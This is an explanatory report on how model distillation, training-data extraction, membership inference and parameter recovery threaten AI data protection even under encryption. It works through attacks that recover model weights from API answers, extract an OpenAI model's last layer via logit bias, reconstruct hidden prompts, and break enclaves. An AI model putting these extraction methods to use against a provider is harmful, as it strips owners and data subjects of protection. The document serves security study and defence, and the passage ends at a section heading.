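# Model distillation and training-data leakage as threats to AI data protection

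## What distillation and training-data leakage are, and what encryption protects

Model distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Training-data leakage occurs when a model's answers reveal text or personal details from its training data. Both can be harmless, since developers routinely distill their own models and a leaked text may be only a nursery rhyme. They become harmful when a rival copies a model's abilities against its owner's wishes, or when the leaked text is someone's home address or novel. In either case, the information leaves through the answers the model gives to customers' questions, which the owner allows on purpose, so nobody has to steal a file or break a cipher.

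Encryption therefore protects data less here than people tend to expect. How much less depends on who can read which data, and when, while a model runs.

### How developers build a language model and sell access to it

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight or parameter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. From the weights and the text so far, the network calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Software turns the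 logits into probabilities and picks a token, and the process repeats.

A training algorithm sets a model's weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes on examples from a very large dataset, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of text, including much of the public internet, and gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers have it imitate high-quality solutions, then give it hard problems and reward successful attempts. Many recent models also generate step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the visible answer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI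 Safety Report 2026*.

The result is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Each document's influence is spread across the weights, so an owner can't simply look up one person's record and delete it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that exact removal requires retraining the model from the beginning or from a saved checkpoint.

A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive text in return. Some APIs also return the probabilities of individual tokens. The weights stay on the provider's machines, which may belong to a company other than the developer. CNAS points out that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon and not to Anthropic.

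### Distillation, with and without permission

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in a 2015 paper. At first the term often meant training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, describes how the term has widened to include collecting a strong model's answers to many prompts and training on the prompt-answer pairs, and using the strong model to grade a weaker model's attempts.

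Most distillation is routine. A company trains a large model, finds it expensive to run, and trains a smaller one on its outputs. The smaller model may fit on a phone, respond faster and cost less per answer, and the company can specialise it for a field such as the life sciences. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists these uses among others. CNAS gives three examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released their weights. OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom-trained versions of its models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls the technique an industry standard. Even in a joint advisory on the recent campaigns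 against American models, the NSA, CISA, and FBI (2026), three US government agencies, acknowledge that distillation is "legitimate and useful" in research.

Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher model's owner, usually through accounts that break the owner's terms of use. The training can be the same as in authorised distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* distinguishes the two by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of those terms, which is hard for the provider to see. A request for a worked solution to a maths problem could come from a schoolchild or from a rival's data-collection software. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every collection method it describes also has benign uses.

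Writers disagree about how broadly to define "adversarial distillation." CNAS limits the term to extraction on behalf of foreign adversaries or entities under their jurisdiction, which would exclude an American start-up that harvested answers from a competitor's model, even though the start-up might be breaking the same contract. Distillation between American companies does seem to be common. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

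Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compares adversarial distillation to a restaurant owner ordering a rival's famous dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. The comparison fits the distiller's access, since the diner never enters the kitchen, but it fits the method less well. A distiller doesn't need to learn how the teacher was made, because training pushes the student's answers towards the teacher's, and the student can get there with quite different weights. How much ability the student gains depends partly on how many outputs the distiller collects and how much computing power it can use for training. Recovering the teacher's weights or architecture by querying it is a separate attack, which NIST calls model extraction.

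### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Developers train a model to learn general patterns, but its weights also retain some specific text from the training data. Memorization occurs when a model retains text closely enough to reproduce it. For example, a model may be able to reproduce famous song lyrics word for word because they appear on so many web pages.

Better engineering might not remove the problem. NIST cites theoretical work by Feldman which found that a learning system must memorize some training examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on new ones. Roughly, an unusual example has few similar ones to generalize from, so the system does best by memorizing it. Larger models, which have more capacity, are also more likely to reproduce training data exactly.

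Extraction is the recovery of training text from a model by prompting it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on web data that includes a sports club's membership list. Years later, someone who asks the chatbot about a member could receive that member's real phone number, even if the list has since been taken offline, because deleting a web page doesn't change the model's weights. NIST reports that researchers have extracted details such as email addresses from certain models at rates above 8 percent, and that extraction succeeds more often when the questioner already knows more. The answers are unreliable and sometimes attach a detail to the wrong person, which makes them less useful to a snoop but can still harm the person wrongly named.

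Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, without recovering any text. NIST's example is a medical study of patients with a rare disease. If a hospital trains a model on those patients' records, anyone who establishes that a neighbour's record was included learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

Training reduces a model's errors on the examples it processes, so its errors tend to be smaller on those examples than on new ones. The simplest membership inference test therefore compares the model's error on the record in question with a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. An error below the threshold counts as evidence that the record was in the training data. More elaborate tests train comparison models with and without such records to learn how the two cases differ. Membership inference can also be part of extraction, since it helps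 an attacker separate real training text from text the model has made up.

### What the usual protections guard

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is moving over a network, and data in use is in a computer's memory while a program works on it. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a company that sells language models, explains that disk encryption usually protects data at rest and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects data in transit. Data in use has traditionally been unencrypted in memory, where the operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it.

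Encryption in use is meant to protect data while they are being processed. Its practical form is the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before placing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation requires it, so the data stay confidential even if an intruder controls the operating system. An enclave can also issue a signed proof of which program it is running. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without ever decrypting them, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI services need.

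A customer's question starts as plain text. TLS encrypts it on its way to the service, where the provider ordinarily decrypts it and passes it to the model. If the provider is a cloud company, that company can read the question and the model's developer may see nothing; Amazon, for one, promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. In a stricter, end-to-end design, only the enclave can decrypt the question. The weights move from encrypted storage into the memory of the machine or enclave that runs the model, where they must also be readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the computation requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Under all of these arrangements, the customer ends up with the answer in plain text.

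The developer normally holds the training data in readable form while preparing it and training the model on it. Encrypting the finished model's traffic does not change what the model has already memorized.

| Protection | What it guards against | Who still has readable data |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Theft of stored weights, training data or logs | Anyone with the key or the authority to use it |
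| Encryption in transit | Eavesdropping on the network | The customer, and the service that decrypts the traffic |
| Encryption in use | Snooping by the machine's operator or by an intruder on it | The program in the enclave, and the customer who receives the answer |
| Access control | Use by people without an account or the right permissions | Every account holder, for the answers they request |
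| Anonymization before training | Disclosure of the names and details that the developer removes | The developer, if it keeps the originals; users, for whatever the filter missed |
| Terms of service | Forbidden uses, through account closure or a lawsuit | The customer, who already has the answers |

Access control covers passwords, identity checks, query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. It is the most directly relevant protection against distillation, because a distiller needs many answers from the model. But NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and detection.

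Anonymization has long fallen short. Researchers showed decades ago, in work that NIST traces to Dinur and Nissim, that an attacker could reconstruct individuals' data from published statistics that named nobody. Removing sensitive material from training text is worthwhile, but filters miss some of it, and heavy filtering can make a model perform worse. Removing sensitive details doesn't protect a copyrighted book, because the author wants to protect the words themselves.

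A company can enforce its terms of service only after someone breaks them, and under American law they offer less protection than they appear to. Sokhansanj argues that breaking them is generally not enough for liability under the federal anti-hacking statute, although using false identities to evade a block could be. Trade-secret law probably doesn't protect a model's ordinary answers, because it requires reasonable efforts to keep information secret and any account holder can get those answers. Copyright doesn't protect them either, because an AI system cannot be an author.

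All of these measures are limited because an authorised user must receive a readable answer, which carries information about the model and its training data. Each answer is a sample of what the model can do, and enough samples make a training set for a student model. Answers also occasionally contain training text, because that text shaped the model's weights. Even an enclave that works perfectly delivers such answers, as it is designed to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list defence against reverse-engineering of the weights as a requirement, but their attack scenarios concern flawed enclaves, stolen keys and tampered software, and don't include a paying customer who saves the answers.

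Stronger privacy can make distillation harder to catch. CNAS observes that cloud companies' promises of confidentiality may keep developers from seeing the signs of a distillation campaign. End-to-end encryption would presumably keep the cloud companies from seeing them too.

### What is at risk, and who loses

A model's abilities are the asset its developer has paid most to create. Companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights, but CNAS stresses that distillation bypasses those defences because it doesn't require the weights. A developer whose model is distilled loses part of its lead to a competitor that avoided some of the development cost. Distillation may also harm the public. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model can acquire its teacher's dangerous capabilities without the teacher's safety measures.

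Sokhansanj is less sure about both losses. He argues that frontier developers themselves trained on shared human knowledge, and that broad new rights over model outputs would protect their commercial position at the expense of open models and everyone who benefits from competition. He also wants evidence that distillation adds much to dangerous capabilities before governments act on that assumption. His opponents have little such evidence. CNAS considers the threat serious enough to act on now, but accepts that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outside analysts have access to neither the models nor the data.

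Hidden reasoning is a narrower asset that developers try to keep secret, typically by withholding the full reasoning trace from users. A rival that obtains the trace can train on worked solutions, whereas ordinary answers might give only the results. The developer also loses control of material it chose not to sell. Sokhansanj allows that the case for trade-secret theft would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning.

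People whose records or writing are in the training data are in the weakest position. A patient whose diagnosis leaks, or a novelist whose chapters do, is usually not a party to the contract between developer and customer. They hold no encryption key, can't close an abusive account, and may not know that their data were in the training set. Defences built for the developer don't necessarily help them. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer places in its model's text and can later test for, may help trace copied answers but doesn't protect the patient. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the result of training, does protect the patient, but NIST states that it does not guarantee protection against model extraction.

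## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers, even when it runs under encryption

A model uses its weights to calculate every answer. If the calculation is simple enough and the answers are precise enough, a customer can work backwards from the answers to the weights. Researchers have recovered all the weights of small models, and one layer of several commercial language models. Encrypting the calculation doesn't prevent this, because the customer still receives the same answers.

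### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easy the recovery can be. One of their targets was the logistic model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The model takes in d numbers about the borrower, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. Writing x for the list of features and w for the list of weights, the relation is

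ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, which anyone who knows p can calculate. The right-hand side is linear in the unknown weights, so each answer gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns (d weights and the constant), so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them, provided that no equation can be derived from the others. Randomly chosen inputs almost always meet that condition.

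With two features, three queries suffice:

| Input | Model's answer | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | The first weight is 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | The second weight is −2 |

The customer now has the whole model, w = (1, −2) and b = 0, and can answer new questions without paying for them. For the input (1, 1), the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, so the original model would answer 0.269. Rounding the answers in the table to three decimal places changes the recovered weights only slightly, to 0.9997 and −2.002.

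Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They copied one logistic model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries, an attack of either size would have cost less than a dollar.

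The researchers also copied two decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, from the service BigML. A tree has no linear equation to solve, but BigML returned a confidence value with each answer, and these values differed enough between branches to show which path an input had taken. Copying one tree took 1,150 queries, and copying the other took 4,013.

Some copied models also exposed training data. Kernel logistic regression, for example, keeps training examples among its parameters, so a person who extracts the parameters learns a good deal about individual records.

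An obvious defence is to return only the label, "yes" or "no", and withhold the probability. In the example, the three answers would become yes, yes and no (counting 0.5 as a yes), which fit countless other weights. No number of labels can reveal the exact weights, because a model with weights (10, −20) gives the same label as the original on every possible input. But a thief may not need the exact weights, since a copy that always gives the right label is useful anyway. Tramèr and colleagues built label-only copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99 percent of possible inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries as using probabilities.

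### Extending the method to neural networks

The parameters of a neural network with several layers are harder to recover, because its output is no longer a linear function of its input. However, many small networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network behaves like a linear model. When a unit switches, the slope of the output changes, and an attacker who finds enough of the points where this happens can work out the unit's weights.

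*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes how cryptographers have refined this idea over several years. Early attacks used the network's raw numerical outputs, and finding the sign of each unit's weights took an impractical amount of guesswork until a later technique solved that problem. Researchers then attacked networks that return only labels. The first such attack, in 2024, took time that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. A faster one followed in 2025, and its designers say its running time is polynomial, which means it grows far more slowly. One step of that attack would still take weeks of computation if done naively.

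*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) found that the faster attack does not always perform as claimed. A single unit that is almost always active can block it, because the attacker has to see the unit switch to recover its weights. Finding an input that makes the unit switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that different sets of weights can define exactly the same network function. For example, an engineer can reorder the units in a layer, or double the weights going into a ReLU unit and halve those coming out, without changing any of the network's answers. So a close match between two models' predictions doesn't prove that their weights match. On two small test networks, the paper's reconstructions agreed with the originals on 98.9 to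 99.9 percent of new inputs, but on two networks that classify small photographs, agreement fell to 56 and 58 percent. These figures overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the experiments relied on internal information that a paying customer wouldn't have.

None of these methods works on a commercial language model. The attacker needs to change an input very slightly and watch the output, but a language model takes in whole tokens, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Language models are also much larger than the models these methods work on, and they contain components the methods can't handle.

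### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided these obstacles by starting at the end of the network. By its last step, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the model's hidden width. The model multiplies this vector by a large table of weights to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, while the published LLaMA models have hidden widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

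This mismatch leaves a pattern in the logits. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden vector of one number, with last-layer weights 2, −1 and 3. If the hidden number is 1, the logits are (2, −1, 3). If it is 2, they are (4, −2, 6). Every list of logits is a multiple of the first, so an observer who sees only the lists can tell that the hidden vector has one number. With a hidden width of two, the lists would all lie in a plane, and the same pattern holds for larger widths. The number of independent directions in a collection of lists is its rank. Once an observer has collected more lists than the model has hidden dimensions, the rank stops rising, and its final value is the hidden width.

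Computers round their numbers, so real data never fit the pattern perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the independent directions in a set of data and measures how much of the data each accounts for. These amounts drop sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the drop came almost exactly at the true width of 2,048. For five of the six open models tested, the method's estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2 model, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 of its dimensions.

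The same procedure yields the last layer's weights, up to a linear change of basis. In the three-token example, halving the weights to 1, −0.5 and 1.5 and doubling the hidden numbers would produce identical logits, so nobody can tell from them which version the developer built. For a real model, the attacker obtains the true table of weights multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

No commercial service handed out complete lists of logits. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers adjust any token's score through a setting known as logit bias. By raising a token's score by a known amount, the researchers could bring it into the reported five and then subtract the increase. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models:

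| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers to keep the two GPT-3.5 figures secret. Carlini and colleagues also warned Google, whose PaLM-2 model had the same weakness. Both companies then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several defenses, including removing logit bias, refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, and adding random noise to the logits. Each would make the API less useful to honest customers, some of whom use logit bias to keep a model's output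 in a required format.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it. They left open whether such attacks add to the threat distillation already poses.

### What customers can still recover

According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers have stopped letting customers bias logits, and they reveal at most the log-probability of each token the model produces. Under those restrictions, the 2024 method no longer works.

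Rough estimates remain possible. Ellis and colleagues sampled enough responses to each prompt in a set that some tokens appeared for every prompt. This gave them a smaller but complete table of log-probabilities, in which they looked for the same drop as before. They then estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights from how long the model took to produce its first token. On 32 open models, whose true dimensions are public, their estimates of hidden width were off by 23 percent on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53 percent on average.

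The method is also expensive. For models with billions of weights, it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million. In 2024, finding the exact width of a GPT-3.5 model cost $200. The API restrictions have therefore made the information more expensive and less precise, and none of it includes the weights. A rival might still want to know roughly how large a competitor's model is, but it couldn't build a copy from that.

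However, log-probabilities can also expose hidden prompts, such as the private instructions a company gives its chatbot. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the same low-dimensional pattern to reconstruct these prompts. In one of their tests, they recovered 60 percent of prompts exactly, compared with 17 percent for earlier methods.

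### The same recovery under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a model on encrypted data. The customer creates a secret key, encrypts the input and sends the encrypted input to the server. The server carries out the model's additions and multiplications on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can read.

A toy cipher shows how this can work. The customer picks a secret number, say 1,009, and encrypts a value by adding a random multiple of that number. To decrypt, the customer removes the multiples of 1,009 and keeps the small number left over, which may be negative. If the server adds or multiplies encrypted values, the customer decrypts the result to get the sum or product of the original values, because decryption removes the extra multiples of 1,009.

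This toy version is easy to break. Real schemes also mix a small random error into every encrypted value, which makes the key extremely hard to find. The errors grow with each operation, especially multiplication, so long computations need a slow step called bootstrapping to shrink the errors. The server has to approximate any function that isn't made of additions and multiplications, such as the one that converts log-odds into a probability.

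The same attack works on the earlier two-feature model, with weights 1 and −2 and a constant of 0, when the server returns encrypted log-odds. To ask about the input (1, 0), the customer encrypts the 1 as 1 + 47 × 1,009 = 47,424 and the 0 as 82 × 1,009 = 82,738. The server multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −2, adds them and returns −118,052. The customer decrypts this by subtracting the nearest multiple of 1,009, which is −117 × 1,009 = −118,053, and gets 1. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) give 0 and −2 in the same way. All three log-odds match the earlier table, so the customer solves the same equations and gets the same weights, while the server learns nothing about the inputs.

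A careless design can even make the theft easier. The customer chose the random multiples 47 and 82 and can see that the server combined them into −117, which gives another equation for the weights besides the one in the answer. Careful designers have the server randomize the encrypted result before returning it, which removes this extra information without changing the answer.

### The same recovery in a secure enclave

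Unlike homomorphic encryption, an enclave does its arithmetic on ordinary, readable numbers. A typical session goes as follows:

1. The processor loads the program into the enclave, takes a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
2. The developer checks the signature and fingerprint, and then sends the enclave the key to the encrypted weights. The customer makes the same check and sends an encrypted question.
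3. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the weights and the question, computes the answer and encrypts it for the customer.

For the input (1, 0), the program computes log-odds of 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 + 0 = 1 and returns 0.731. It returns 0.5 for (0, 0) and 0.119 for (0, 1). The customer decrypts the three answers and again finds b = 0 and w = (1, −2).

The customer in these examples can recover the weights under either technology, because the attack uses only pairs of questions and answers, and any system that runs the model correctly has to produce the same pairs. Cryptographers define secure computation to mean that participants learn nothing beyond what follows from their own inputs and outputs. Here the weights follow from those inputs and outputs, so the definition doesn't rule out recovering them. Approximation errors in homomorphic encryption may make the recovered weights slightly less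 precise, as rounding does. This reasoning doesn't extend to attacks that rely on timing, because an enclave or an encrypted computation can change how long a model takes to respond.

A provider that wants to stop parameter recovery must change what the customer receives, for example by withholding probabilities, adding noise or limiting the number of queries. It can do any of these with or without encryption.

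Encrypted computation protects the weights and inputs from whoever operates the machine. A hospital can ask a model on a cloud company's computers about its patients without showing the company their records. A developer that rents those computers can keep its weights secret from the company, either by running the model in an enclave or, with homomorphic encryption, by also encrypting the weights under a key it shares with the customer. This protection is worth having because someone who could copy the weights directly would get the entire model at once, without having to solve equations for the parameters.

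### When encryption fails at its own job

Enclaves are also vulnerable to the machine's operator. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the enclaves in recent Intel and AMD server processors. They placed a homemade probe, built for less than $1,000, between a server's memory and its processor. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could watch for repeated patterns and recover secret keys, including keys that sign an enclave's proof of identity. An operator with such a key could convince a customer that a program was running in a genuine enclave when it wasn't, and the researchers extended this deception to Nvidia's protected AI chips. The attack requires control of the server's system software and physical access, which a cloud company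 has to every machine it rents out. Intel and AMD don't claim that their enclaves can withstand physical attacks of this kind.

TLS, which encrypts messages in transit, hides their content but not their size or timing, and chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Whisper Leak, a November 2025 paper from Microsoft researchers, showed that an eavesdropper could often infer the topic of a conversation from the pattern of these pieces. The researchers trained software to pick out questions about money laundering from unrelated traffic to 28 language models. They then simulated traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic. For many of the models, the software caught 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. A government could use such a tool to find people who ask about a banned subject, without reading their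 messages. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to their streamed responses to disguise the size of each piece.

A flaw in the ciphers themselves would be more serious for everyone who relies on encryption. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Its announcement, which Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), cites discoveries by AI companies that affect some encryption now in use. Officials added that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Otto links the advisory to lattice cryptography research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, but Goldwasser writes in *In the age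 of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the disclosures behind the advisory were separate and private.

The lattice research is somewhat relevant to homomorphic encryption, since most practical schemes rely on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports a new quantum attack on some versions of Ring-LWE, a problem that many of those schemes depend on. CIRG estimates that using the attack against the current US post-quantum standards would take far more resources than is practical. Even if the encryption holds, a model's answers could still reveal its weights to the customer, who has the key and can read those answers.

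## What a student model learns from a teacher's answers and reasoning

No published method recovers all the weights of a commercial language model, but a rival doesn't need them if it can train a student model to give similar answers. How much the student learns depends on what the rival can collect from the teacher. The probabilities a teacher assigns to possible next words contain more information than the words it outputs, and its written-out reasoning has proved far more useful than its final answers.

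### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The original method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, which uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, trains the student by reducing the cross-entropy,

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum covers every option. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

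Suppose a teacher continues the phrase "The tea was" with "hot" (probability 0.7), "warm" (0.2) or "cold" (0.1). One student gives the same probabilities, while another swaps those for "warm" and "cold". The cross-entropy is 0.802 for the accurate student and 0.871 for the other, so training can correct the mistake. If the distiller has only a single word sampled from the teacher, and that word is "hot", the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357, for both students, and the distiller can't tell from it whether "warm" is likelier than "cold".

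A sampled word also overstates the teacher's confidence. At each training step, the student's logit for a word moves in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. With one sampled word, the target is 1 for that word and 0 for the others. If a student starts with a probability of 1/3 for each word, its logits move like this:

| Word | Teacher's probability | Change when training on all three probabilities | Change when training on the sampled word "hot" |
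|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.7 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| warm | 0.2 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| cold | 0.1 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

The errors average out over many samples, because "warm" and "cold" also appear. But estimating the 0.2 probability to within roughly one percentage point would take about 1,600 samples, and a distiller who collects text usually has only one continuation of any given passage.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean also softened the probabilities. A large network is often so sure of its top choice that the other options have probabilities close to zero and barely affect the cross-entropy. Dividing every logit zᵢ by a number T, called the temperature, evens them out:

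pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student uses the same temperature during training and T = 1 afterwards.

The probabilities a teacher gives to unlikely options help the student learn. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the researchers' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. Once they had corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for other digits, such as an 8 with a faint left side.

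### Learning from text alone

Commercial services now reveal few probabilities or none, so a distiller of someone else's model normally trains on text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out this version for machine translation. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the student minimises

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

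Each term is the loss on one token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer up to that point. Minimising the sum maximises the probability that the student would write the whole answer. Kim and Rush trained on the translation their teacher scored highest, whereas people who distil language models usually train on sampled answers. Engineers call training on example answers supervised fine-tuning, and it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote them.

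Each token in such an answer is a single sample, like "hot" in the example, and has the same weakness. A long answer makes up for this with many tokens, each in a slightly different context. A bare answer to a maths problem may be three tokens long and contains almost no information about how to solve the next problem. A full solution can be thousands of tokens long, and most of them are small steps that the student could learn to take.

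### Early imitators copied the style

In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The imitation models looked impressive at first, and crowd workers rated about 70 percent of their answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

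Tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 percent before training on general ChatGPT conversations and 15 percent afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The student had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the crowd workers often didn't notice the factual errors.

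The same model's score rose to 27 percent when the researchers trained it more narrowly, on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test. CNAS likewise notes that a distiller can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Gudibande and colleagues nevertheless concluded that starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

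### Reasoning traces transferred more ability

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that showed its reasoning in full. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes distilling R1 into six smaller models. The company fine-tuned existing open models on about 800,000 samples it had collected, some 600,000 of which were reasoning problems with worked solutions.

DeepSeek also ran a useful comparison. It took the same 32-billion-weight base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained one copy on R1's samples and another by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems by itself, and training makes the attempts that succeed more likely in future. The scores below are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt:

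| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy did better on every test, by up to 25 points, and scored fairly close to a teacher about twenty times its size. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so the distillation was authorised.

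A student model can improve with far fewer samples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the researchers kept it from stopping early. Its score on MATH500 rose from 84.0 to 93.0 percent.

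The choice of problems mattered. The researchers had picked the 1,000 from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A random 1,000 from the same pool gave only 36.7 percent on AIME, while the entire pool gave 53.3. (AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so the gap between 50.0 and 53.3 is a single problem.)

A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics that a model of this size hasn't already seen in pre-training. More likely, the base model already had most of the ability and learned from the traces how to use it, by working at length, checking its steps and starting again after a mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues favour this explanation. The imitation models in Gudibande's study had much weaker base models and were trained mostly on finished replies, which show little of this process. Both differences probably contributed to the better results of 2025.

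### Why distillers combine traces with reinforcement learning

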